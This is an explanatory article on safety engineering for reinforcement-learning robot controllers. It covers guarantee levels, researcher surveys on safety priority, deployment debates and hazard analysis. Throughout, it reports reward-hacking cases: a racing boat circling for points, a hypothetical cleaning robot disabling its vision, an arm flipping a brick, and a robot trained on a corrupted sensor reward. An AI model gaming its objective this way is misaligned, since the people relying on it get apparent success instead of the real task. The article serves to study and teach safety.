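# Safety engineering for reinforcement learning in robots and computer systems: expert views, current measures and open problems

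## How a learned controller works and how it can cause harm

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Engineers use it to build controllers, the components that turn a machine's sensor readings into its next command. Learned controllers now operate legged robots, robot arms and small vehicles. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from the field, also lists successful uses of RL in data centres, fusion reactor plasma and computer chip design.

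Safety engineering for RL covers the methods that keep such controllers from injuring people, breaking equipment or disrupting the systems they run. It draws on two older disciplines, control theory and RL itself. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes control theory as starting from a model of the machine, which provides guarantees under known conditions, and RL as starting from data, which provides adaptability but loses those guarantees. Much of the research it reviews tries to combine adaptability with guarantees.

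An invented example illustrates the basic terms. A wheeled robot carries boxes through a warehouse where people walk, and ten times a second it must choose what to do. The *state* is the robot's situation at that moment: its position and speed, the weight of its load, the direction of the drop-off point, and the distance to everything nearby. The *action* is the command to its wheels. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. Today it is usually a neural network, a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training.

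Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, a delivery earns 100 points, and nothing else adds or subtracts points. A box that arrives after 20 seconds then adds about 13.4 points to the return at the start of the trip, and a box that arrives after 30 seconds adds about 4.9. The discounting strongly favours hurrying, even though nobody wrote a rule about it, and the reward does not take people into account.

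At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the robot's movements. The learning algorithm records what happened, estimates which actions led to higher returns and shifts the weights so that the policy produces those actions more often. Real systems have the same parts. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged research robot whose policy takes in 24 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation and acceleration, and the direction of the goal) and outputs eight joint positions. The reward is the distance the robot has moved in the desired direction since the last time step.

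### From simulation to the machine

Trying actions at random is slow and rough on hardware, so most teams train in simulation, where a physics program can run thousands of copies of a robot side by side. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes training a four-legged robot in 8,192 simulated worlds at once. After training, teams load the policy onto the real machine, and often its weights never change again.

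No simulator matches reality exactly, so training sometimes continues on the machine itself. As and colleagues did this with the four-legged robot, a robot arm and a remote-controlled race car. The car parked correctly in simulation but often overshot its goal in reality. The arm found and approached a cube but often failed to lift it. After roughly ten minutes of further training, the arm succeeded almost every time. A person still had to reset the robot between attempts and oversee safety.

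A team can also skip simulation and train on the physical robot. Lupu and colleagues' robot learned to walk from scratch this way in about an hour. But it weighs 1.2 kg, and its designers expected heavy wear and made the parts easy to replace. For real systems in general, learning from scratch is likely to be slow and highly unsafe, according to As and colleagues.

### Harm during learning and harm after deployment

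A policy performs worst early in training, and the learning algorithm also makes it deliberately deviate from the best action it knows, because it could not otherwise find a better one. Brunke and colleagues treat this as a long-standing dilemma of RL, since the actions that yield new information may be unsafe. The robot itself is usually what gets damaged. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which presents a method for reducing falls during training, names hardware damage as the main harm to avoid, though all its experiments ran in simulation. In a laboratory, engineers can at least fence off the floor and stay within reach of the stop button.

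After deployment, the policy is competent and normally no longer experiments. But exposure is much greater, because the robot works long hours with less supervision, around people who had no part in building it. An error too rare to show up in a week of testing can matter a great deal over a year of service. How much it matters depends on the robot's body as well as its policy. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) records 38 falls of a lightweight humanoid under learned control, on surfaces that included concrete, and the only damage came from loose screws and glue. Thirty-eight comparable errors by a loaded warehouse vehicle among pedestrians would be far more dangerous.

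Moving the trials into simulation removes nearly all the harm during learning. It does not by itself reduce harm after deployment, and it creates a new hazard because the policy is first used on a real floor when the robot is deployed. If the robot keeps learning in service, a setting that Lupu and colleagues want to make practical for researchers, both kinds of harm arise in the same place.

### Four sources of failure

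Harm can come from an objective that omits something, a dangerous trial action, a distribution shift, or a faulty sensor or part.

The warehouse reward counts boxes and leaves out people, so a policy that brushes past a worker to save a second scores better than one that waits. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known real case, which comes from a boat-racing game. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, and the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

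A robot can try dangerous actions during training even when the reward is right. *BricksRL* (2024), a platform for RL on LEGO robots, begins every training run with ten episodes of random actions. This is harmless on a two-wheeled LEGO vehicle, but a robot carrying 200 kg of boxes would move in arbitrary directions at arbitrary speeds. A penalty for collisions does not help at this stage, because a policy trained from scratch learns from the penalty only after the robot has hit something.

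A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a controller encounters in training and those it encounters in use. In one experiment, As and colleagues deliberately produced such a shift by training their four-legged robot on a restricted range of speed and turning commands, then running the real robot on commands it had never received. Its performance was limited until further training made it more robust to them. Distribution shifts are dangerous because a neural network returns an action for any input. If a worker in the warehouse climbs a ladder, and no ladder appeared in training, the policy still outputs wheel speeds, with no indication that they are a guess.

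Hardware faults change the machine that a policy controls. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), researchers damaged a rear leg of a simulated four-legged robot. It was one of the two legs that push the robot forward, and the learned policy could no longer propel the robot effectively. They modelled the damage on common mishaps, such as debris in a joint or a link broken by an impact. Sensing errors can be subtler. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy transferred from simulation to a real robot succeeded every time with most of the objects it had to push, but 88 percent of the time on a repositioning task. The failures probably occurred because the vision system lost track of the object.

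These causes also combine. A hardware fault can corrupt the reward, and training then optimises the controller for the corrupted reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simulated robot whose motion sensor malfunctions under hard impacts, which inflates the reward. A standard algorithm trained on this corrupted reward ended with lower true performance than one trained without the corruption.

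*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave several of these problems their common names. It uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking, meaning a high score through a loophole). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or carry its office habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). A fifth problem, scalable oversight, arises when people can check only occasionally whether the robot is meeting its goal, for example when it must tell whether a stray object belongs to somebody. The list has no separate entry for broken parts.

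*Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns* (Crowe, 2016), an article in the robotics trade press, quoted Olah as calling these "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The description "minor" is now out of date, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as a practical, daily issue and gives the example of a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task.

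### Why reading the code is not enough

Conventional software safety depends on people being able to trace a requirement through the design and code to a test. If the requirement is "stop if anyone is within one metre", a few lines of code implement it, and a reviewer can read them to confirm that they do. If someone later rewrites the route planner, the stopping routine stays the same.

With a policy network, a reviewer cannot trace a safety requirement to the code that meets it. The code contains instructions for multiplying and adding, and it would be identical for a policy that stops for people and one that runs them over. The two policies differ in their weights, and no single weight stands for "person" or "one metre", so a reviewer cannot mark any part of the network as meeting the requirement. Retraining to repair one behaviour changes weights throughout the network and may alter behaviours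 that worked. Tests also help less than usual, because good behaviour in one state does not guarantee good behaviour in a slightly different one. Brunke and colleagues count the interpretability of learned policies and provable safety guarantees among the practical hurdles to using RL on real robots.

Examining the reward function instead is not enough, even though it is often short and readable. The boat's endless loop resulted from the scoring rule combined with a lagoon and targets that reappear. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without examining the whole training environment. For a warehouse, that means the simulator, the layout, the simulated pedestrians and every shortcut these allow.

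Some software safety engineering still applies to learned controllers, because ordinary code surrounds the network and engineers can review it in the usual way. In *SLIM* (2025), for example, a four-legged robot carries an arm, and the slower network that makes high-level decisions must never hold up the stream of low-level commands to the legs, or the robot could topple over. A reviewer can trace this timing requirement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise holds that software safety engineering applies in some respects to AI systems in general but cannot suffice alone.

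### Three strengths of guarantee

If nobody can tell whether a controller is safe by inspecting its network, claims about its safety need a scale. Brunke and colleagues provide one in which each safety constraint is a function $c$ of the state, the action and random disturbances. The constraint holds when $c \le 0$. For the warehouse robot, $c$ could be one metre minus the distance to the nearest person.

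At Safety Level I, training *encourages* the policy to satisfy the constraint. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but the policy may still earn a higher return by violating the constraint. In the delivery example, a 20-second route close to the workers earns 13.4 points and a 30-second detour earns 4.9. If the short route carries a 1 percent risk of a collision halfway, and a collision subtracts 100 points and ends the trip, the risk lowers the route's expected return by about half a point. This is much less than the route's 8.5-point advantage over the detour, so training on this reward still favours the short route.

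Level I also includes limits on an average. The cost that builds up over a trip, in expectation, must stay under a budget $d$:

$$E\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d$$

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of RL with limits, uses this form. For a budget, the cost has to count violations, for instance one point for each time step the robot spends within a metre of someone. If the budget is an average of two points per trip, a robot that makes 99 trips without a violation and spends 200 steps of the 100th pressed against a worker still meets it, because it averages exactly two.

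Safety Level II requires the constraint to hold *with a stated probability* $p$ at every time step:

$$\Pr(c_k \le 0) \ge p$$

How strict that requirement is depends on $p$ and on how often the controller makes decisions. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, so $p = 0.999$ still permits an average of 36 violating steps per hour.

Safety Level III requires $c_k \le 0$ for every constraint at every time step, which is Level II with $p = 1$. One machine can have constraints at different levels. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on commands, such as a maximum motor speed, are typically hard constraints, while limits on the state, such as distance, may be soft. In their review, RL methods that don't use a model of the robot mostly reach Level I. Methods that learn the missing parts of a known model, or that correct a learned controller's output before it reaches the motors,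 typically reach Level II or III.

The scale covers safety only in the sense of respecting constraints. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) identifies three other meanings in the literature: consistent performance, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for people to intervene. For example, a Level III proof that the robot keeps its distance doesn't show whether anyone can stop it.

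Brunke and colleagues stress that even a guarantee that a controller will always satisfy its constraints depends on assumptions. Typically, disturbances are assumed to stay within a known bound, which a wet floor may exceed. Their review also does not cover perception and assumes that the controller receives measurements of the state, possibly noisy ones. A robot whose camera misses a worker can therefore satisfy every constraint in its own calculations and still drive into him.

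## What researchers say about the priority of safety

Since 2016, several research groups have asked people who work on AI how much attention AI safety should get. A large majority of respondents want more safety research. But most of them publish at machine-learning conferences, and the questions were about AI in general. There is much less evidence of what roboticists think, just one survey about robot software and statements by a few individuals.

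### Support for more safety research

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey from September and October 2019 of researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that AI safety should have more priority than it had at the time.

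AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked researchers a similar question since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2,778 people who took part in October 2023 were 15 percent of those the team contacted, and all had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Each person received only some of the questions, so 1,329 people answered the one about safety research. Of these, 70 percent wanted society to give such research more priority.

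AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's fourth round, which dates from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Support for more safety research was 72 percent.

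| Fieldwork | Survey | Response rate | Answers to the safety question | Want more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 17% | up to 524 | 68% |
| June–Aug 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 10% | up to 1,580 | 72% |

In 2016 the share was much lower. Zhang and colleagues report 47 percent and Grace and colleagues 49 percent for the same survey. Only 167 people answered the question that year, so the difference amounts to about three people. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise since then, because the margin of error was about 8 percentage points in 2016 and 2.5 in 2023. But it could easily explain the change from 68 to 72 percent, since the 2022 figure alone has a margin of nearly 6 points.

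Wording may also explain part of the difference between 2016 and 2019, since Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition of AI safety after consulting researchers in the field. AI Impacts kept its own definition, which makes its figures easier to compare with one another. It added four publication venues in 2023, but respondents from the two original conferences held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

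In all these questions, respondents compare what they want with the present. They can answer "more" without having to give up anything else, such as speed, money or performance. Two people can also give the same answer while disagreeing about how much safety research already exists. The 70 percent therefore shows how many respondents want a change, but not how they would rank safety against other goals.

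The 2023 survey also asked participants to compare one safety problem with other problems in AI. They read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The racing boat that circled for points is a small example of this problem. Among those who answered, 54 percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet participants did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

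### Different meanings of safety

Zhang and colleagues described AI safety to their respondents as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". For example, a warehouse robot is more robust if it stops for a worker even in unfamiliar lighting, and it follows its operator's intentions better if it doesn't take shortcuts to earn reward.

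AI Impacts' definition was broader in covering any AI-related research, but narrower in requiring that the main aim be to minimise the risks of AI systems. Its 2016 examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), policy research and work on long-term threats to human existence. A respondent could want more policy research and work on long-term threats without having a view on robots.

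The same definition leaves out risk reduction that comes from making a system more capable, which includes a lot of useful work in robotics. Improving a robot's ability to detect people, for example, makes it both more capable and safer, but a respondent following the definition closely might not count that work as safety research. The 70 percent figure could therefore understate support for the engineering that matters most on a warehouse floor.

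The rest of the AI Impacts questionnaire suggests that respondents were probably not thinking mainly about robots injuring people. Its questions about robots concern what they will be able to do, such as fold laundry or run a five-kilometre race on two legs. The 2023 survey also listed eleven worrying scenarios, none of which involved a machine injuring a bystander. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

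A survey from University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different impression of how much researchers worry about safety. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, then sorted 3,718 answers by hand into categories, with up to three per answer.

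Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). "Performance", meaning limits in accuracy and robustness, accounted for 4.0 percent, as did "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. Lack of transparency in a model's reasoning accounted for 3.8 percent, lack of human oversight for 1.9 percent and unspecified fears about safety for 1.6 percent. The last five categories, which all have some bearing on learned controllers, together cover at most 15.3 percent of answers, and probably fewer, because one answer could fall into several categories.

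More respondents may care about safety than this result suggests, because each could name only one main worry. Somebody whose main worry is deepfakes may still want robots tested more thoroughly. Respondents also had in mind the AI that people were using in 2024. For "performance", O'Donovan and colleagues give the example of an AI system conveying wrong information with confidence, which is a complaint about chatbots. A robot that misjudges a distance would fit the same category, but few respondents were probably thinking of one.

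O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers for forecasts, particularly of the probability of human extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This criticism applies less to the question on safety research, where researchers state a preference. The bigger problem with that question is how broad the term "safety research" is.

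In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 percent to the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks. Because the question involved a trade-off, the answers are stronger evidence of priorities than a wish for more research. But few robot builders face that choice. They have to decide, for example, whether their machine should move more slowly when people are near, even if it then makes fewer deliveries.

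Surveys of specialists in AI risk have even less to do with robots. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) summarises the results. The experts judged that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of risk are more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm. With cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. A warehouse robot killing one worker would fall far below this threshold, so the study cannot show how these experts rank ordinary machine accidents.

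Of these surveys, the one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the subject, with a question that covers self-driving vehicles. It asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five of the issues on a scale from 0 to 3. Ensuring that autonomous vehicles are safe and preventing failures of critical AI systems were both among the five highest-rated issues. However, nearly every issue scored about 2.5, so the top five had only a small lead, and respondents evidently considered almost all the issues important.

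### Who answered

In each of the large surveys, at least 83 percent of the researchers contacted did not take part. The teams also calculated their published response rates differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started their questionnaire. The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3 percent of those invited.

Low response rates distort a survey's results if people with one opinion are more willing to answer than people with another. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example in a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the AI Impacts results. About 40 percent of respondents had put at least a 10 percent probability on human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Christiano pointed out that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be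 only about 20 percent. He did not claim that the bias was this large, and he asked for evidence about its size.

The same reasoning applies to the question about safety research. Suppose that a share $p$ of all invited researchers wants more of it, and that these people are $k$ times as likely to respond as the rest. Their share among the respondents is then

$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1 - p)}$$

In 2023 this share was 70 percent. If supporters were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true figure would be about 54 percent. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 44 percent, which is not a majority. Given the overall response rate of 15 percent, this second case would mean that about 24 percent of supporters and 8 percent of everyone else responded.

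Grace and colleagues have reasons to doubt such a large gap. They paid participants to raise the response rate and limited what the invitation revealed about the survey's content. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. Only about 10 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of AI smarter than humans, so committed campaigners cannot have dominated the sample. This evidence doesn't show what non-respondents think, but it makes a modest bias more plausible than an extreme one.

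A larger problem for robotics is whom the surveys invited. O'Donovan and colleagues took their sample from four categories of arXiv, an online archive of research papers: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They did not include arXiv's separate robotics category. Roboticists who had also posted papers under machine learning could still enter the sample, but their answers are mixed with everyone else's. AI Impacts also recruited from general AI and machine-learning venues and from no specialist robotics conference.

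People who deploy robots are probably even rarer among survey respondents, since many of them work at companies that publish little. In the London survey, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who responded were more likely to work in academia than those who did not. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 AI Impacts survey thinks it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team drew its sample.

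### The argument that testing will catch problems

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, participants were split over whether advanced AI would pursue goals its designers did not intend, and whether this would be dangerous. One common objection was that people will test AI systems, notice the problems and add safeguards before release.

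This objection is partly right for robots. A team can test a machine on a closed floor, where frequent faults show up quickly. After only a few real trials, As and colleagues saw that their car overshot its parking place and that their arm failed to lift the cube.

Rare faults are harder to rule out by testing. If a robot works for $n$ hours without a serious failure, and such failures occur independently at a constant rate, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. To show that serious failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours, a team needs about 30,000 hours without one. That would take one robot nearly three and a half years of running day and night, or a hundred robots less than two weeks. Either way, the result would apply only to the policy and conditions tested. If the team retrains the policy, or the customer's warehouse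 has ladders that the test floor lacked, the 30,000 hours provide much weaker evidence.

Other interviewees replied that designers would not choose an objective that causes such trouble. The boat race counts against this, because its designers chose the game's own score and did not foresee the loop. Some thought that developers would solve the problem in their normal work. This is plausible where a fault also ruins the product, as when a robot arm cannot pick anything up. It is less plausible for a delivery robot that is on time but occasionally comes too close to people, because the customer may not notice anything wrong until somebody is hurt.

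Another objection was that alignment does not have to be perfect. How imperfect it can be depends on how much harm an error would cause. An error rate of one in a hundred is acceptable for a robot folding towels but not for a vehicle responding to pedestrians.

Of 55 participants who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended to skip this question with people who rejected the underlying arguments, so interest in the whole group was probably lower. Some of those who declined wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first. Such examples now exist in RL, including the simulated robot that was rewarded for hard impacts because its motion sensor was faulty. The interview summary does not report separate results for robotics or RL researchers, so it is unclear whether they take the problem more seriously than the others.

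### Roboticists on when to deploy

In a survey published in 2020, García and colleagues questioned people in service robotics, the branch that builds robots for places such as homes, hospitals and shops. Fifty-eight percent of respondents called safety certification a major challenge. Certification means demonstrating to an outside body that a product meets a safety standard. The figure does not measure how highly respondents rank safety, because they may object to the cost or paperwork of certification, and it is not specific to learned controllers. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of how roboticists rank the safety of learned controllers, so the main evidence is what individual roboticists have argued.

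In a 2026 interview, Sergey Levine, a robot learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that safety is one of the harder parts of the problem. He does not think it prevents deployment, because developers can choose tasks and hardware that limit the harm a robot can do. He favours letting robots learn from experience in the field.

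The harm a robot can do depends partly on its hardware. A moving body has energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. The moving part of a light robot arm, weighing 2 kg and travelling at half a metre per second, carries a quarter of a joule. A loaded warehouse vehicle of 300 kg at 1.5 metres per second carries about 340 joules, more than a thousand times as much. The same mistake by the same kind of neural network can therefore nudge a person in the first case and break their leg in the second. Keeping a robot light and slow reduces this danger even if nobody understands the network.

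But a gentle arm prevents only some kinds of harm. It can still hand a patient the wrong medicine, knock over a pan of hot oil or hold a knife. Preventing these harms depends on which tasks the robot is given, and a robot that can follow any spoken instruction is hard to confine to harmless tasks. Companies also have a commercial incentive to build stronger robots, because customers will pay for robots that lift heavy things and work close to people. Whether companies hold back in such cases is already at issue in a lawsuit against the humanoid robot maker Figure AI.

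A strong argument for Levine's preference for learning in the field is that no simulator or test floor contains everything that happens in real use. A fleet also encounters rare events much sooner than a single robot. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, one robot working 16 hours a day would encounter it about once in 20 months, while a fleet of 100 would encounter it about every six days. Engineers could then study the recording and retrain the policy.

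The drawback is that every fault occurs at a customer's site. A dropped towel gives the company useful data and does almost no harm, but if a robot falls onto a child, the company learns of the fault too late to prevent the injury. Near misses can sometimes provide the same data without an accident, but the robot can't record one if its sensors never detected the child.

Robots can learn from experience without experimenting around people. A company can run a fixed policy in the field, collect recordings, train a new version elsewhere and test it before release. Customers are still exposed to the policy's faults, but not to actions the robot tries just to learn from them. Each release also changes the policy's weights, so evidence from the old version only partly applies to the new one.

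Other roboticists want guarantees or separate safeguards before robots work near people. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, advised in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that people stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots. A large humanoid that loses its balance uses a lot of energy to recover, and its limbs can strike anyone close by. Brooks does not expect such robots to share spaces with people until someone builds a version that is much safer to be near. His objection is mainly to the robot's body, so a better-trained policy would only partly address it.

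One argument for requiring safety guarantees before deployment is that companies gain from field data while the risk of injury falls on workers and passers-by, who may never have agreed to take part. It is also easier to add protection before thousands of robots are in use than to recall them afterwards. However, guarantees depend on assumptions, such as that a camera never misses a person, and researchers disagree about how much can be proved mathematically. For many household tasks, nobody has written down all the conditions that a proof would have to cover. A rule requiring complete proof would keep out dangerous machines, but also a towel-folding arm that can hardly hurt anyone.

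Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, has argued for a route between the two. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for customers to use, then collecting data from them as they work. The robots would then depend less on their learned components at the start. But a reliable robot is not necessarily safe, because one that completes 99.9 percent of its deliveries can still be dangerous in the remaining 0.1 percent.

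All three men have founded or co-founded robotics companies, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards assessments by people with a financial stake in a technology. The three men's positions are closer than they first appear, because Levine too relies on a safeguard outside the learned policy when he recommends light hardware and harmless tasks. Their disagreement is harder to resolve when a company wants to move from the light arm to the 300 kg vehicle. A good record with towels is little evidence of how the vehicle will behave among pedestrians, and collecting that evidence in the field would put those pedestrians at risk.

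## Deciding what counts as unsafe

Someone has to define what a 300 kg vehicle must never do, in terms a computer can check, before anyone can judge whether it is safe among pedestrians. So far, the warehouse robot has had to stay one metre away from people, a distance chosen only for illustration. Engineers derive real limits through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a machine could do harm.

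### From a list of harms to a limit

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a procedure that suits the warehouse robot. The team first lists everything that needs protection, without ranking it: workers, visitors, goods, shelves and the robot itself. For each item, it then lists the ways harm could reach it, without yet considering causes. For example, a worker's leg is exposed to a moving vehicle, and a box is exposed to falling. The team then traces a chain of events that would turn each exposure into an accident. It can choose a quantity to measure and a limit for it only after these steps.

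| Exposure | Possible cause | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a worker | A shelf hides the worker from the camera | Minimum distance at a given speed |
| Box falls on someone | Robot turns sharply with a high stack | Maximum sideways acceleration |
| Battery catches fire | Cooling fan fails | Maximum cell temperature |
| Robot brings down a shelf | Position estimate drifts | Minimum clearance from shelving |

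Older methods help find the causes. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a system's functions and considers what happens if each one acts too late, too strongly or not at all. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is used to find commands that are dangerous in certain circumstances even when every component works. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places both methods in the tradition of functional safety, the discipline that limits how often a protective function may fail dangerously and checks that systems meet those limits. STPA is especially relevant to learned controllers because a policy can drive past a blind corner at full speed even when no component has failed.

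The first row of the table still needs a number. Suppose the robot travels at $v_r = 1.5$ metres per second, takes $t = 0.2$ seconds to react and then brakes at $a = 1.5$ m/s², while a worker walks towards it at $v_p = 1.6$ metres per second. By the time the robot has stopped, the gap between them has shrunk by

$$v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + v_p\left(t + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) \approx 3.0 \text{ metres}$$

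One metre is therefore enough only at speeds below about 0.47 metres per second. If a wet floor halves the braking, the distance needed at full speed is 5.3 metres. Each number in the formula needs its own evidence. Where contact is part of the job, engineers can limit force instead. Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate.

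A safety rule can be precise enough to check and still be wrong. Odinokov and Yavorskiy, of the company SafePi.ai, give the example of a humanoid in a kindergarten that must place objects at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. Software can use this rule to label thousands of simulated scenes as safe or unsafe. But they take the 10 cm as given in this example, and a can 11 cm from the edge will still fall if a child bumps the table hard enough. Checking each robot separately can also miss dangers that several robots create together. For example, a group of warehouse robots that are all working correctly can block one another and an emergency exit.

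### Why a penalty in the reward is fragile

A penalty in the reward puts a price on harm, and somebody has to choose the price. The earlier delivery example, with 100 points per box, a 20-second short route and a 30-second detour, shows how hard that is. The short route again carries a 1 percent risk of a collision that happens halfway and ends the trip, and the detour now carries a 0.1 percent risk of the same. For a route of $n$ time steps with collision risk $p$ and penalty $P$, the expected return is

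$$(1-p)\,\gamma^{n} \cdot 100 \;-\; p\,\gamma^{n/2} P$$

A robot that never moves earns zero.

| Penalty | Short route | Detour | Best choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 4.7 | Short route, with one collision per 100 trips |
| 10,000 | −23.3 | 2.7 | Detour |
| 100,000 | −352.8 | −17.2 | Standing still |

With a collision penalty of 1,000 points, equal to the reward for ten deliveries, the time saved by skipping the detour is worth more than the added risk. At 100,000 points, even the small risk of a collision on the detour outweighs the reward for the delivery. The detour is the best choice only if the penalty is between roughly 2,400 and 22,000 points, and calculating that range requires already knowing the risks.

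The risks also change. If the warehouse gets busier and the risk on the detour rises to 0.5 percent, a penalty of 10,000 makes standing still the best choice. If the short route's risk falls to 0.2 percent at night, the robot returns to the short route under the same penalty, even though that route is still twice as dangerous as the detour. Rare collisions are also hard to learn from. At a risk of 0.1 percent per trip, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 training trips contain no collision, and then the penalty has no effect on what the policy learns from them.

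Even a well-chosen penalty applies only to what the reward measures. In 2017, Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the brick. A collision penalty can fail in the same way. If only a contact sensor in the front bumper triggers it, a robot that clips people with the side of its load receives no penalty. Training methods that keep the constraint separate from the reward remove the need to set the size of the penalty by hand, but they rely on the same sensor.

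### Conditions that geometry cannot express

A robot that hands someone a kitchen knife can respect every limit on speed, force and distance and still present the blade first. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for common-sense constraints of this kind, which are too numerous to list in full. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or give peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. The same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it is directed. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist George Pappas contrasts pouring hot water into a mug with pouring it onto someone's hand.

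Many of these constraints can be written as geometric conditions once somebody has thought of them. For example, "keep the blade pointed away from people" is a condition on the blade's angle. But the robot first has to recognise the knife and tell which end is the blade, and the engineers have to anticipate each dangerous object, such as knives, scissors and broken glass.

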